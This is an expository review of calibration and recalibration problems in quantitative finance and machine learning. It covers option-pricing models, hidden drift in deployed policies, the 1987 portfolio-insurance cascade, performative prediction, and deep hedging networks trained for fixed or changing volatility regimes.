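Fitting prices more closely can make a model's parameters less stable. Suppose a three-month and a four-month call both trade at an implied volatility of 20%, and the next day the four-month quote rises to 20.5%. A model with a single volatility, refitted to both quotes, moves to about 20.25% and misses each by a quarter of a point. A model with one volatility for the first three months and another for the fourth can fit both exactly, but its fourth-month volatility has to rise from 20% to 21.9%. If the new quote was partly noise, the exact fit turns a small pricing error into a large error in the fourth-month volatility.

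These measures don't give a hedger's losses. Relative entropy isn't measured in money, and it counts a change in parameters as risk even if the hedger holds options that offset the change. Feng and colleagues also leave out Type 3 risk, which they say particularly affects hedging.

### Models that agree on today's option prices

A model can match the price of every call and put exactly and still be wrong about how the share price moves. Call prices at all strikes for one expiry determine the probability distribution of the share price on that date, but not how the price gets there or how its level on one date affects its later moves.

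Suppose a share costs 100 today. On a first date it will be at 90, 100 or 110, and on a second date at 80, 100 or 120, in both cases with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The two models below agree with all these probabilities, and in both the share has no price trend:

| Price on the first date | Model A: price on the second date | Model B: price on the second date |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 or 100, equally likely | 80 (¾) or 120 (¼) |
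| 100 | 80 (¼), 100 (½) or 120 (¼) | 100 for certain |
| 110 | 100 or 120, equally likely | 80 (¼) or 120 (¾) |

Every call and put that expires on either date has the same price today in both models. For example, a call with a strike of 100 that expires on the second date is worth 5. But a call whose strike will be set at the share price on the first date is worth 5 in Model A and 3.75 in Model B.

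The ordinary call's value also differs between the models once the share moves. If the share rises to 110 on the first date, the call is worth 10 in Model A and 15 in Model B. If the market then prices it at 10, a user of Model B will have to refit the model. A hedger may therefore first notice that a model's dynamics are wrong when its parameters change, after already relying on those dynamics.

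The best-known evidence that this matters for realistic models is *A Perfect Calibration! Now What?* by Schoutens, Simons and Tistaert (2004). They compared the prices of exotic options, which have more complicated payoffs than ordinary calls and puts, across models that priced the ordinary options identically. *Calibration Risk for Exotic Options in the Heston model* summarises their results as a price range of 15% for lookback options, 40% for cliquets and 200% for barrier options. A lookback option's payoff depends on the highest or lowest share price before expiry. A cliquet is a series of options whose strikes are reset at the start of each period, much like the delayed-strike call in the example.

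Cont's comparison of a jump model with a local volatility model is another example of the same problem. The calibration method adds to the ambiguity. Guillaume and Schoutens's *Bid-Ask Spread for Exotic Options under Conic Finance* notes that different plausible ways of calibrating models to the same liquid options lead to different probability distributions.

Fitting ordinary option prices more closely cannot show which of these models is right. A hedger needs other evidence, such as the history of price moves or the market prices of exotic options. Such evidence matters even more for a neural hedge, because the policy learns from whole simulated paths and can pick up features that the calibration never tested.

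### Building the refits into the model

Another way to deal with the contradiction is to let parameters change inside the model. Richter and Teichmann (2014) do this in *Discrete Time Term Structure Theory and Consistent Recalibration Models* by separating a model's state, which may move randomly, from its parameters, which ordinary models hold fixed. In the Heston model, today's variance is part of the state, while the long-run variance is a parameter. The model remains consistent if a refit changes only the state, but a user who changes a parameter has in effect rejected yesterday's model.

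They introduce the method with interest rates. In the Vasiček model, the interest rate R on very short loans tends to return to a fixed level:

dR = (b − aR) dt + σ dW

where dW is a random shock. The parameters a, b and σ and today's rate are usually too few to match the prices of bonds of every maturity. The Hull–White extension adds a function of time, c(t), to the bracket, and a user can choose c(t) so that the model matches all of today's bond prices exactly. But tomorrow's refit will generally produce a new c(t) as well as new values of a, b and σ.

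A consistent recalibration model simulates these changes. It first moves the interest rate forward one step with the current parameters and calculates the new bond prices. It then draws new parameters from a separate random process and recomputes c(t) so that the model still gives exactly those bond prices with the new parameters. Changing the parameters therefore causes no jump in prices, and traders cannot make a riskless profit from it. The new parameters only affect how prices move from then on.

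Richter and Teichmann extend the method to option prices and describe a version based on the Heston model. Here the extension adds independent random moves to the share price, so it can increase the basic model's uncertainty but not reduce it. If option prices imply a volatility of 20% over the next month, the extension can make up the difference for a basic model with 19%, but a basic model with 21% cannot fit. Richter and Teichmann prove that the method works if and only if the parameters meet a condition of this kind at every step, and they expect that the condition will often leave plenty of parameters to choose from.

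*Consistent Recalibration of Yield Curve Models* (Harms, Stefanovits and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on 2,454 daily yield curves for euro area government bonds, from September 2004 to April 2014. A yield curve gives the interest rate for each maturity. In an ordinary Vasiček model with a Hull–White extension, a single random shock drives the whole curve, so the next day's actual curve is generally impossible under the model. Harms and colleagues prove that if the speed of mean reversion (−β in their notation, a above) varies randomly over a wide enough range, the model can come arbitrarily close to any curve in a large class, which makes the next day's curve a possible state of today's model.

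They also counted the independent patterns in which yields at 33 maturities moved together. The market typically showed five to nine, and the ordinary models only one. With randomly changing parameters, the models produced three to five, which is still too few. This test doesn't show whether hedges based on the models lose less money.

The added realism requires the simulation to carry the whole yield curve forward as part of its state, rather than a single interest rate. Generating 100,000 paths of 240 steps on a cluster of 48 processors took about 10 minutes for the Vasiček version and about 20 minutes for a version based on the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model, which keeps the short interest rate from becoming negative. The second version also failed for most of 2009 and most of 2012 to 2014, because no permitted extension could fit both the yield curves and their volatility.

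The user must also specify how the parameters change, and this second model may be wrong too. Harms and colleagues let the parameters follow simple random processes and estimated their trends and volatilities from rolling windows of 100 business days. These estimates varied over the sample, so a user who wants to keep them current still has to recalibrate.

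## Changes that a deployed policy's own data cannot show

The refits described so far all use market prices, which a hedger can observe without trading. Many other policies determine which data they collect. Suppose a shop orders 20 sandwiches a day and sells all of them. If demand rises from 21 to 40, its records still show 20 sales a day, and refitting a demand model to them every night leads to the same order of 20.

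*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) explains when this happens and what an operator can do about it. In the paper's setting, one operator runs many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. In each period, the operator observes a unit's state (its stock), takes an action (an order) and records an outcome (the profit). A hidden variable, such as local demand, also affects the outcome.

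The simulator leaves out the demand level. For each combination of state and action, it contains one outcome, averaged over the demand levels of the calibration period. If the mix of demand levels later shifts, these averages become wrong.

The operator can ignore the problem and keep the policy that is optimal in the original simulator. Another option is passive adaptation, refitting the simulator only to on-policy data, the outcomes of the actions that the deployed policy took. The operator can also explore by trying other actions at any unit and at any time, or run an experiment that randomises the actions of a sample of units for a period fixed in advance.

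### Visible and invisible drift

Parikh and colleagues call a drift hidden if it makes a new action best in a state where the deployed policy does not take that action. On-policy data can sometimes reveal a hidden drift. If demand at the shop falls to 12, the drift is visible because the records show eight unsold sandwiches a day, and the owner can work out that a smaller order would have earned more. A rise in demand from 20 to 40 is invisible because the same records fit many levels of demand that call for different orders.

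Whether a drift is visible also depends on the model that the operator refits. A simple model estimates each combination of state and action separately:

estimate = (n₀ × simulator's value + sum of recorded outcomes) / (n₀ + number of recorded outcomes)

Here n₀ is the weight given to the simulator's value, measured in observations. Suppose the simulator gives a profit of 30 for an order of 20 and 25 for an order of 30. After a year of ordering 20, the estimate for that order rests mostly on real outcomes. The estimate for an order of 30 is still exactly 25 because no outcomes have been recorded for it, even if that order would now earn 45. Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in. A model with a single demand curve for all order sizes would avoid this flaw, since evidence about one order would change its estimates for the others.

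### The cost of never trying the other action

If the simulator is still correct, collecting other data cannot help. Let V(σ) be the expected total reward of a strategy σ over the whole period of operation, and let σ₀ be the strategy of always following the simulator's optimal policy. Parikh and colleagues prove that, as long as the simulator describes the system correctly,

V(σ) ≤ V(σ₀) for every strategy σ

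This includes strategies that refit, explore or experiment. The optimal policy for the simulator is then also optimal for the real system, so no other strategy can do better.

After an invisible drift, the loss from not trying anything else can be large. Parikh and colleagues construct an example with one unit and two actions. The first action always earns the same amount. At calibration the second earns less, so the simulator's optimal policy always takes the first. But every time the unit takes the first action, the payoff of the second rises by D. (A fishing fleet that works one ground while the stock in another recovers is in a similar position.) The payoffs are equal after T₀ periods. If the periods run from 0 to T, the loss compared with the best policy fixed in advance is at least

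D ((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4

This holds however often the operator refits, because the recorded outcomes of the first action always agree with the simulator.

If D = 0.1 and T₀ = 10, the second action's payoff starts 1 below the first's. With T = 109, there are 110 periods. A good plan takes the first action for 60 periods, by which time the second's payoff is 5 higher, and then takes the second for the remaining 50. This earns 250 more than never switching. With T = 209, the plan switches after 110 periods and earns 10 more in each of the remaining 100, or 1,000 in total, so doubling the time after the payoffs cross quadruples the loss from never switching.

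In this example the operator's own actions cause the drift, and the second action's payoff stops rising once the unit switches to it. An operator who tried the second action after 20 periods, found it ahead by 1 and stayed with it would gain only 90 of the possible 250. If the payoff rose whatever the unit did, never switching over the 110 periods would lose 495. The loss therefore grows quadratically whether or not the operator causes the drift, provided the drift continues throughout. If the advantage stopped growing, the loss would grow only in proportion to time.

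### When known structure reveals the drift

An operator may know how each level of demand affects sales and be unsure only how common each level is. Let ν be the vector of the shares of K demand levels, and θ(z, k) the average outcome of a state and action z at level k. The overall average is then

m(z) = Σₖ νₖ θ(z, k)

Each combination the policy visits gives one such equation for the unknown shares, and the shares must also add up to 1. Parikh and colleagues stack the values of θ for the visited combinations and a row of ones into a matrix G. They prove that on-policy data determine the shares, whatever their values, if and only if G has rank K, meaning that K of the equations are independent. The operator can then calculate the average outcome of every action, including those no unit has tried.

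Suppose that when demand is low, orders of 3 and 5 both sell 2 items on average, and when it is high, they sell 3 and 5 respectively. If the machines order 3 and sell 2.8 on average, demand is low in 20% of cases, so an order of 5 would sell 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4 on average. But suppose there is also a medium level, at which both orders sell 3. An order of 3 sells out at both medium and high demand, so the data show only that these two levels together make up 80% of cases. Average sales from an order of 5 could be anywhere between 2.8 and 4.4, depending on how that 80% is split.

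The operator may not need to know the exact share of each demand level. If every mix of levels that fits the data leads to the same best order, passive adaptation finds that order anyway. This helps an operator with a reliable demand model, but it depends on the values of θ being correct. If customers start to respond differently to the same stock, the calculation may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

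### What it costs to find out

Without such structure, the operator has to try other actions. Parikh and colleagues compare a system that has not changed since calibration with one that has changed only in combinations of state and action that the current policy never visits. The two systems produce identical data until some unit tries one of these combinations.

Suppose each trial lowers the expected reward by at least p in the unchanged system. A test raises a false alarm there with probability α, and misses a real change in the other system with probability β. Parikh and colleagues prove that the strategy behind any such test must satisfy

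expected loss in the unchanged system ≥ p (1 − α − β)

If p is 10 and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, checking costs at least 8.5 on average. The bound allows for one trial being enough, but with noisy sales an operator would usually need many more.

An operator can cap this cost by estimating each proposed trial's loss in the simulator and approving only trials within a budget, but the cap also limits detection. With a budget of C at each of k reviews, the chance of detecting a change is at most α + kC/p as long as the working model equals the original simulator. For α = 0.05 and p = 10, four reviews with a budget of 1 each have at most a 45% chance of detecting the change.

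Exploration has no such cap, and its data are harder to use. If an algorithm tries large orders mainly at machines that have sold well, the plain average of the outcomes overstates what large orders would earn elsewhere. The operator can correct this by dividing each outcome by the probability that the algorithm chose that action, provided this probability is never zero. In an experiment, the probabilities are fixed beforehand, so the plain average is enough for the machines in the sample.

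### Vending machines with a hidden rise in demand

Parikh and colleagues compare these strategies in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, using no real data. The machines stand in nine zones, and the operator chooses one of six order quantities for each machine every day. Demand at a machine is low, medium or high, but the operator never observes which.

Demand can rise in one corner zone above the quantity that the simulator's policy stocks, and it can fall in the opposite corner. On-policy data show the fall but do not directly show the rise. The study combines five speeds of shift with five ways of dividing it between the corners, giving 25 scenarios. Half of the shift takes between about two and 230 days, depending on the speed. The study repeats the scenarios with the shift confined to the corners or spread to the other seven zones as well, and with cheap or expensive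 ordering mistakes. Unsold items stay saleable for four more days in the cheap version but only one in the expensive version, where disposal and warehouse orders also cost more.

The passive strategy uses the known values of θ to estimate the mix of demand levels each day. Every 28 days, the main experimental strategy decides whether to run new tests. The study also includes two standard exploration algorithms, upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, and Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn version of the model.

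When mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 4%, because that policy already stocked the machines almost to capacity. For expensive mistakes, the table shows percentage gains over the policy that never refits. The first two columns show medians over the five speeds when the whole corner shift is a rise in demand.

| Strategy | Rise in one corner zone | Rise in most zones | No change |
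|---|---|---|---|
| Passive adaptation | +16.0 | +50.9 | +0.7 |
| Experiments every 28 days | +11.1 | +72.0 | −1.1 |
| UCB | −5.4 | +34.8 | −26.4 |
| Thompson sampling | −42.4 | +49.7 | −94.7 |

Passive adaptation did best when the rise affected a single zone, with gains of 12% to 18% at all but the slowest speed. The data did not fully determine the mix of demand levels, but every mix that fit the data led to the same orders. The experiments gained less, partly because two of their three tests were in zones where nothing had changed.

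Passive adaptation also used data from neighbouring zones, at half weight, and in this case the neighbours had not changed. Without their data it did better still, with gains of 11% to 35% across the five speeds. Borrowing data also hurt in some scenarios where much of the shift was a slow fall in demand. The original policy did best in those scenarios, with passive adaptation 1% to 3% behind.

When demand rose in most zones, an experimental strategy was best in 16 of the 25 scenarios, but it led by more than 2% in only ten. Thompson sampling was best in eight and led by more than 2% in six. Passive adaptation usually reached the right orders here too, but later. It gives every past day equal weight, whereas each observation from a test counts as eight ordinary ones. The experiments' lead may therefore come partly from faster updating, and weighting recent data more heavily might have narrowed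 it.

Other checks also weakened the case for elaborate experiments. In a fleet of 27 machines, experiments outperformed passive adaptation by 25% after a permanent shift, but by only 2% when demand reversed every 256 days and not at all when it reversed every 128. Choosing tests at random worked as well as ranking them by their simulated gain. The simulator's contribution was to estimate each test's cost and give a reason to skip some tests when nothing had changed.

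### Why a small hedger can score every hedge

A hedger who trades too little to move the market can use past prices to evaluate any holding, so it does not have the shop's problem. Suppose a share closes at 100, 103 and 99 on three days in a row. A desk that held 0.5 shares over the first interval and 0.6 over the second had a profit of 0.5 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.9. At the same prices, holdings of 0.4 and 0.7 would have given −1.6.

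If volatility doubles, the change appears in the price record whatever the desk holds. Passive recalibration can still be late or fit the wrong kind of model, but the desk does not need to hold a bad hedge to learn about the change. An engineer who refits a robot's simulator has less information, because the data cover only the movements the robot has made.

The hedger loses this advantage when its trades affect prices. A desk that has never sold more than 1,000 shares at once has no record of what selling 100,000 would do to the price. Buehler and colleagues' method can include this effect in the simulator, but someone still has to estimate it from trades of a similar size. Even small desks can move prices together if many follow the same rule, because they trade in the same direction at the same time. Prices from before they adopted the rule do not show this effect.

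### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%, by far its largest one-day fall. Many people blamed portfolio insurance, a hedging strategy based on the Black–Scholes theory. A fund can limit its losses on shares by buying a put option, the right to sell them at a fixed price. Portfolio insurers instead reproduced the put by selling as the market fell and buying as it rose, usually in index futures (contracts on the future level of a share index).

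Suppose shares cost 100 and a fund wants the protection of a three-month put with a strike of 90. At 20% volatility and zero interest, following the Black–Scholes delta means selling 13.5% of its shares. If the price drops at once to 90, the required total rises to 48%, so the fund has to sell another third of its original holding in a falling market. Refitting the model can also trigger sales. If the price is still 100 but the fund raises its volatility estimate from 20% to 30%, the required total rises from 13.5% to about 22%.

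These sales have little effect on the price when one small fund makes them. But suppose all the insurers together sell enough after every 1% fall to push the price down by another 0.5%. The second fall causes more sales, and the total decline is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2%. If each fall is 90% as large as the one before, the total is 10%. At 100% or more, the decline continues until other investors buy or the insurers stop.

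The Brady Commission, a presidential task force, described the crash as a cascade of this kind. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, quotes its estimates for 19 October. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on the New York Stock Exchange, out of total sales of just under $21 billion. In the futures market, portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion, over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Fischer Black, who co-developed the Black–Scholes model, noted that the few very large sellers that day all seemed to use strategies that sell after a fall.

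Estimates of the insurers' share vary. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which uses a regulator's data on large traders, attributes to them only 12% to 24% of the short-side volume in S&P 500 futures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that futures trading and the strategies based on it made the declines faster and worse but were not the sole cause of the crash.

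Shiller objected that these sales figures do not measure the effect of inventing portfolio insurance, because some of the insurers' clients would probably have sold anyway. Investors had long used stop-loss rules, under which they sell after a fall. In a survey just after the 1987 crash, 5.5% of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some form of stop-loss policy. In the days before the 1987 crash, about half of the institutions and a third of wealthy individuals had thought or talked about the crash of 1929. Shiller considered this unusual awareness of a possible crash at least as important as the cascade.

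The trading records show what the insurers sold, but estimating where prices would have gone without those sales requires a model of how sales move prices. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, point out that conventional models fail to explain falls as large as the one in 1987. Their model adjusts for the different pace of trading in different markets, and its predictions are consistent with that fall. The sales could therefore plausibly have had a large effect, but frightened investors might have sold even without portfolio insurance.

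Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, explains that the crash also undermined two conditions that all portfolio insurance programmes relied on: low trading costs and prices that move without jumps. Most programmes met their guaranteed minimum returns, but many performed worse than expected. A simulator calibrated to earlier prices would have assumed both conditions, and any mismatch with the market would have appeared only when the insurers had to sell.

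### When retraining settles down

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction, in which predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the resulting data, the new model changes the rates, which change the data again.

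Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears when the model is in use. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data from the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of loss(z, θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

The process settles down if three numbers satisfy

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε is the most the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by 1. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. The cascade calculation above has the same form, since each round of sales causes a fall that is a fixed fraction of the previous one.

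Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p when the model predicts a probability of p, and the loss is the squared error. Then ε is 0.2 and β and γ are both 2, so each round of retraining cuts the prediction's distance from 0.75 to a fifth of what it was. Starting from p = 0.5, retraining gives 0.7, 0.74, 0.748 and so on towards 0.75, where the prediction is correct and retraining doesn't change it.

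If the condition fails, retraining may cycle without converging. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. More data cannot stop this, because each model already fits the data generated under the previous one perfectly.

The theorem requires a loss with positive curvature everywhere, but a neural network's loss normally doesn't have this as a function of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without this requirement, under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. The original theorem also requires a given model to produce the same data distribution whenever it is deployed, so it doesn't cover a market that changes for other reasons while the hedger retrains.

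A model that no longer changes when refitted may still not be the best one. In the coin example, the average loss is 0.1875 at p = 0.75 but about 0.1833 at p = 0.83. The higher prediction is less accurate, but it makes heads more common and so makes the coin easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best model are close if the data respond only weakly to the model. A shop that orders 20 sandwiches and sells all 20 also gets the same order from every refit, but that is no evidence that 20 is the right number.

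## Experiments on policies trained for a fixed or a changing market regime

A small hedger can observe every price move regardless of its position, so its policy could in principle adapt to a new regime without anyone refitting the simulator. Mueller and colleagues show that the usual way of randomising a simulator undermines this ability. They study problems in which the policy cannot affect the market, mainly option hedging, and call uncertainty about the simulator's parameters "ambiguity".

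### One hidden volatility per path

In static randomisation, a method also used in robotics, the simulator draws a volatility at the start of each path and keeps it until the end. The policy isn't given this volatility, so on the first day it needs a hedge that works reasonably well across the range of possible volatilities. Each daily return gives some information about the volatility, and after enough days the policy can infer it quite precisely. The best hedge in the simulator is then close to the one for a known volatility.

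In one of the experiments, the variance comes from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape a = 5.93 and scale b = 0.16. Its average is b/(a − 1), which corresponds to a volatility of 18%. After n daily returns r, Bayes' rule gives another inverse-gamma distribution with

a′ = a + n/2 and b′ = b + 125 Σ r²

where 125 is half the number of trading days in a year, and the formula ignores the tiny average daily return. The standard deviation of this distribution, divided by its average, is 1/√(a′ − 2). It shrinks with the number of days, whatever the returns are.

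Suppose a policy observes 64 days at a volatility of 10%, and then volatility triples. If the squared returns equal their average values, the best estimates in the fixed-volatility simulator are:

| Returns observed so far | Estimated volatility | Relative uncertainty about the variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 50% |
| 64 days at 10% | 11.4% | 17% |
| The same, then 5 days at 30% | 13.4% | 16% |
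| The same, then 64 days at 30% | 22.1% | 12% |

The estimate after five days at 30% volatility would be 22.8% without the 64 calm days, but with them it is still slightly below 22.8% after 64 days at 30%. The calculated uncertainty also keeps falling while the estimate is badly wrong, because volatility cannot change in this simulator.

The problem extends beyond volatility. By Doob's theorem in Bayesian statistics, uncertainty about a fixed parameter goes to zero as observations accumulate, provided the observations are independent and different parameter values produce different distributions of data. Even without these conditions, more observations can't increase the average uncertainty about the parameter.

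### A volatility that can change during the path

Mueller and colleagues propose a small change to the simulator. Each day, it draws a new hidden volatility from the original distribution with probability α, and otherwise keeps the current one. They set α to 0.01, so a regime lasts 100 days on average and about half of all 64-day paths contain no redraw. Between redraws, prices behave exactly as in the original simulator.

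Because this simulator can redraw volatility, the five days at 30% in the example could follow a redraw just before the jump, or volatility could have stayed the same for all 69 days. Although a redraw on any given day is unlikely, the first explanation is already more than six times as probable as the second. A good policy in this simulator therefore quickly gives less weight to the calm period.

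The general principle, stationary ambiguity, concerns the distribution

πₜ = distribution of the hidden state on day t, given all observations up to day t

This distribution changes daily as new returns arrive. Ambiguity is stationary if the statistical behaviour of πₜ doesn't depend on t. The uncertainty may be greater in turbulent markets than in calm ones, but it must not shrink or grow just because the hedge has been running longer. A sufficient condition is that the hidden state and the observations are jointly stationary and the policy can observe an infinite past.

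In practice the past is finite, so Mueller and colleagues simulate a warm-up period during which the policy observes prices but cannot trade. They also criticise the common practice of starting every Heston path at the same variance. A policy that cannot observe the variance then faces no uncertainty about it on the first day, but the uncertainty grows with time.

A simulator can have stationary ambiguity and still be unrealistic. For example, a simulator with a fixed volatility and an infinite observed past satisfies the definition, because that past determines the volatility exactly and the policy's uncertainty is zero every day.

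A simple investment problem shows how long an outdated estimate can last. An investor decides each day how much of a share to hold, without knowing its price trend. Before seeing any returns, the investor expects a trend of 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The true trend is about 36% a year for five years, then −16% a year for the next five, and the share's volatility is 15%.

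Mueller and colleagues derive the best investment rule in closed form. With these formulas, an investor who assumes a fixed trend estimates it at 33% on average at the switch. Five years later the average estimate is still 10%, so the investor on average still holds the share. If the investor assumes a gradually varying trend, the average estimate is 22% at the switch and falls below zero after about 160 trading days. This investor earns less in the first five years but much more over all ten years.

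### Which other remedies avoid the problem

An investor who maximises the worst outcome over a range of fixed trends that includes zero never invests. This policy is robust, but useless to an investor who thinks a positive trend more likely. A less extreme approach minimises the largest regret, which is the shortfall against someone who knows the trend. Mueller and colleagues prove that an investor following this approach must eventually act almost as if the trend were known, and in their simulation the rule also adapts slowly to the switch. The over-specialisation comes from assuming a fixed trend, whether the investor averages over its possible values or prepares for the worst one.

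Another option is to limit what the policy can observe. A policy that sees only the current share price cannot estimate volatility well, so it won't specialise quickly. But it may not recognise high volatility, and so may hedge badly when mistakes are most expensive. Mueller and colleagues therefore prefer to put the uncertainty into the simulator and let the policy use the full price history.

Discarding only old data is a milder restriction, and it worked well in a robotics simulation. In *LeMémoire* (2026), Pinon, Orsini and colleagues trained a model to infer hidden physical conditions, such as friction, from a memory of its past actions and their outcomes. In training, everything in the memory came from the same conditions, much as in static randomisation. They then changed the conditions every 25 attempts at a pushing task. The model succeeded in 56.8% of attempts with its full memory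 and 66.3% when it used only the last 50 actions and outcomes. The same model trained without a memory succeeded in 51.0%. When the conditions stayed fixed, the short memory was never more than about five percentage points worse than the full one. A short memory can therefore be an alternative to retraining that takes less computation, but someone has to choose its length, much as Mueller and colleagues have to choose α.

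### What the hedging networks infer about volatility

Mueller and colleagues test their simulator on three hedging problems, each lasting 64 trading days:

- The first option is a straddle, which pays the distance between the final share price and its starting price. The share follows the Black–Scholes model with an unknown volatility.
- The second is a straddle on a Heston share. The policy observes the variance, but doesn't know the correlation between shocks to the share price and shocks to variance.
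- The third is a call on the worse of two shares, with both volatilities and the correlation between the shares unknown.

In each problem, one policy learns in a simulator with fixed hidden parameters and the other in a simulator that redraws them with probability 0.01 a day. Both policies can trade only the shares. Both are recurrent neural networks, which carry memory from one day to the next. Training minimises a weighted average of the losses, in which the largest loss has about 55 times the weight of the smallest.

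Both forms of randomisation worked when there was no price history before the hedge and the true volatility was constant. Mueller and colleagues compared the two policies for the first straddle with a Black–Scholes hedge at the average volatility. The Black–Scholes hedge did slightly better than the policies when the true volatility was between about 12% and 17%, but much worse when the true volatility was far from the average. The fixed-regime policy was usually a little better than the changing-regime one, as expected when the regime is fixed.

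The researchers then tested whether the networks had learned to estimate volatility, which is not part of the training objective. They froze each hedging network and trained a second, small network (a probe) to predict the hidden volatility from the first network's memory. The probe's error fell as the hedging network trained, so the memory had gained information about volatility. After training, the error also fell along a path for the fixed-regime policy, but levelled off for the changing-regime policy.

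On a path where volatility jumped from 10% to 30%, the probe's estimate rose quickly for the changing-regime policy and its uncertainty band widened. For the fixed-regime policy, the estimate rose more slowly and the band stayed narrow, as in the Bayesian calculation above. A probe can only show that the memory contains this information, but the losses after a regime change are evidence that the information affects the hedge.

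Networks can learn this kind of inference very accurately in simpler problems. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict sequences of zeros and ones whose probabilities changed at hidden times. The best networks nearly matched the optimal Bayesian predictor for the pattern of changes in their training data. If the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned exactly when to expect them. On sequences with a different pattern of changes, the networks were no longer assured of predicting optimally. A hedging policy probably also learns the rate of regime changes in its simulator, so the choice of α matters.

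For the first straddle, results were similar across a wide range of α. The policy behaved like the fixed-regime one when α was very small, and did poorly even at constant volatility when α was very large. At α = 1, the simulator draws a new volatility every day, which is how Mueller and colleagues describe the method in *Robust deep hedging*. Calm and turbulent days then average out within each path, so the policy hardly ever trains on a long spell at 10% or 30% volatility.

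### Planted regime shifts

In the main test, each policy observes 64 days in one regime. The regime then changes, and the policy hedges for 64 days in the new one. The hedge is equally difficult whichever regime came before, so any effect of the earlier regime must come from what the policy inferred while observing it.

The fixed-regime policy for the first straddle did well only if volatility stayed close to its earlier level. It did worst when volatility was low before trading and high afterwards. The changing-regime policy's results depended much less on the earlier volatility, though it did worse when volatility was low throughout. The table shows risk as a percentage of the starting share price. For each problem, it gives the pair of regimes that most favoured each policy.

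| Hidden parameters | Pair that most favours | Fixed-regime policy | Changing-regime policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of one share | Changing-regime policy | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| | Fixed-regime policy | 5.42 | 5.93 |
| Heston correlation | Changing-regime policy | 18.47 | 16.98 |
| | Fixed-regime policy | 21.41 | 21.46 |
| Volatilities and correlation of two shares | Changing-regime policy | 4.77 | 3.79 |
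| | Fixed-regime policy | 0.81 | 1.16 |

In the volatility problem, training for changing regimes lowered the risk by 1.48 in the best case and raised it by 0.51 in the worst, each a difference of about 9%. The percentages understate how much the choice of policy matters, because the risk includes the option's whole payoff with no premium subtracted. With no price trend, both policies have the same mean loss, and their losses differ only in how widely they spread around that mean.

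For the option on two shares, the extra robustness can have a large downside. In absolute terms, the changing-regime policy gains more in its best case than it loses in its worst, but in the worst case its risk is 43% higher.

Mueller and colleagues also varied how long the policy observed the first regime, from 4 to 128 days. The fixed-regime policy had a larger worst-case loss after a shift when the observation period was longer. The advantage of changing-regime training persisted when they minimised the variance of losses instead, and when they replaced the straddle with a combination of a bought put and a sold call.

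### Why average scores barely differ

The same policies score almost equally when tested on random paths from either simulator. In the volatility problem, the fixed-regime policy has a risk of 10.31 in the fixed-regime simulator, and the changing-regime policy has 10.33. In the changing-regime simulator, the fixed-regime policy has 10.19 and the changing-regime policy 10.15. These differences of 0.02 and 0.04 are much smaller than the difference of 1.48 in the planted shift. A developer who saw only these scores could conclude that the choice of simulator hardly matters.

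Large shifts are rare even in the changing-regime simulator. Volatility is never redrawn in about half the hedges, and when it is, the new value is often close to the old one. Most paths therefore look much like fixed-regime paths, on which the fixed-regime policy does well.

If the market changed regime exactly as the simulator does, the average would be accurate, and training for changing regimes would reduce this measure of risk by only 0.04. A developer has reason to prefer such training if they judge that large shifts happen more often than in the simulator, or that the firm couldn't afford the loss from one. To judge this, they need to know the loss for each kind of shift, which an average doesn't show.

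Run and Ding (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt to recent experience without changing their weights. They argue that neither a high average return nor success on new tasks is enough to show that an agent can adapt to change. They recommend measuring how well the agent recovers after a shift, and how its results depend on the frequency of shifts and how easily it can observe them.

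### A backtest on S&P 100 shares

Planted shifts can show how a policy fails, but not how often it fails that way in a real market. Mueller and colleagues therefore tested both kinds of policy on prices from 2016 to 2025 for the shares that made up the S&P 100 index at the end of 2015. They fitted the distribution of volatilities to data from 2006 to 2015.

Each hedge lasted 128 trading days, after a 32-day warm-up. For each payoff, the researchers trained one policy of each kind and used it for all shares and dates. The fitted volatility distribution is wide, with a median of roughly 23% and a long upper tail, which they cut off at 100% for training. Simulated prices follow the Black–Scholes model between redraws, so neither simulator contains price jumps.

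The study compares the networks with two recalibrated Black–Scholes hedges, which update their volatility estimates every day. One weights all past returns equally. The other gives the latest squared return a weight of 6% and reduces the weight of older ones by 6% a day, so half the total weight falls on about the last 11 days.

On the call, put, straddle and strangle (a straddle with a gap between its two strikes), all four methods had similar risk, though the fixed-regime network had slightly lower risk than the rest. On the other six payoffs, the changing-regime network always had the lowest risk, often substantially lower than the fixed-regime network's. The fixed-regime network mostly beat both Black–Scholes hedges, but not on the put-and-call combination, where the hedge with the fast-moving volatility did better.

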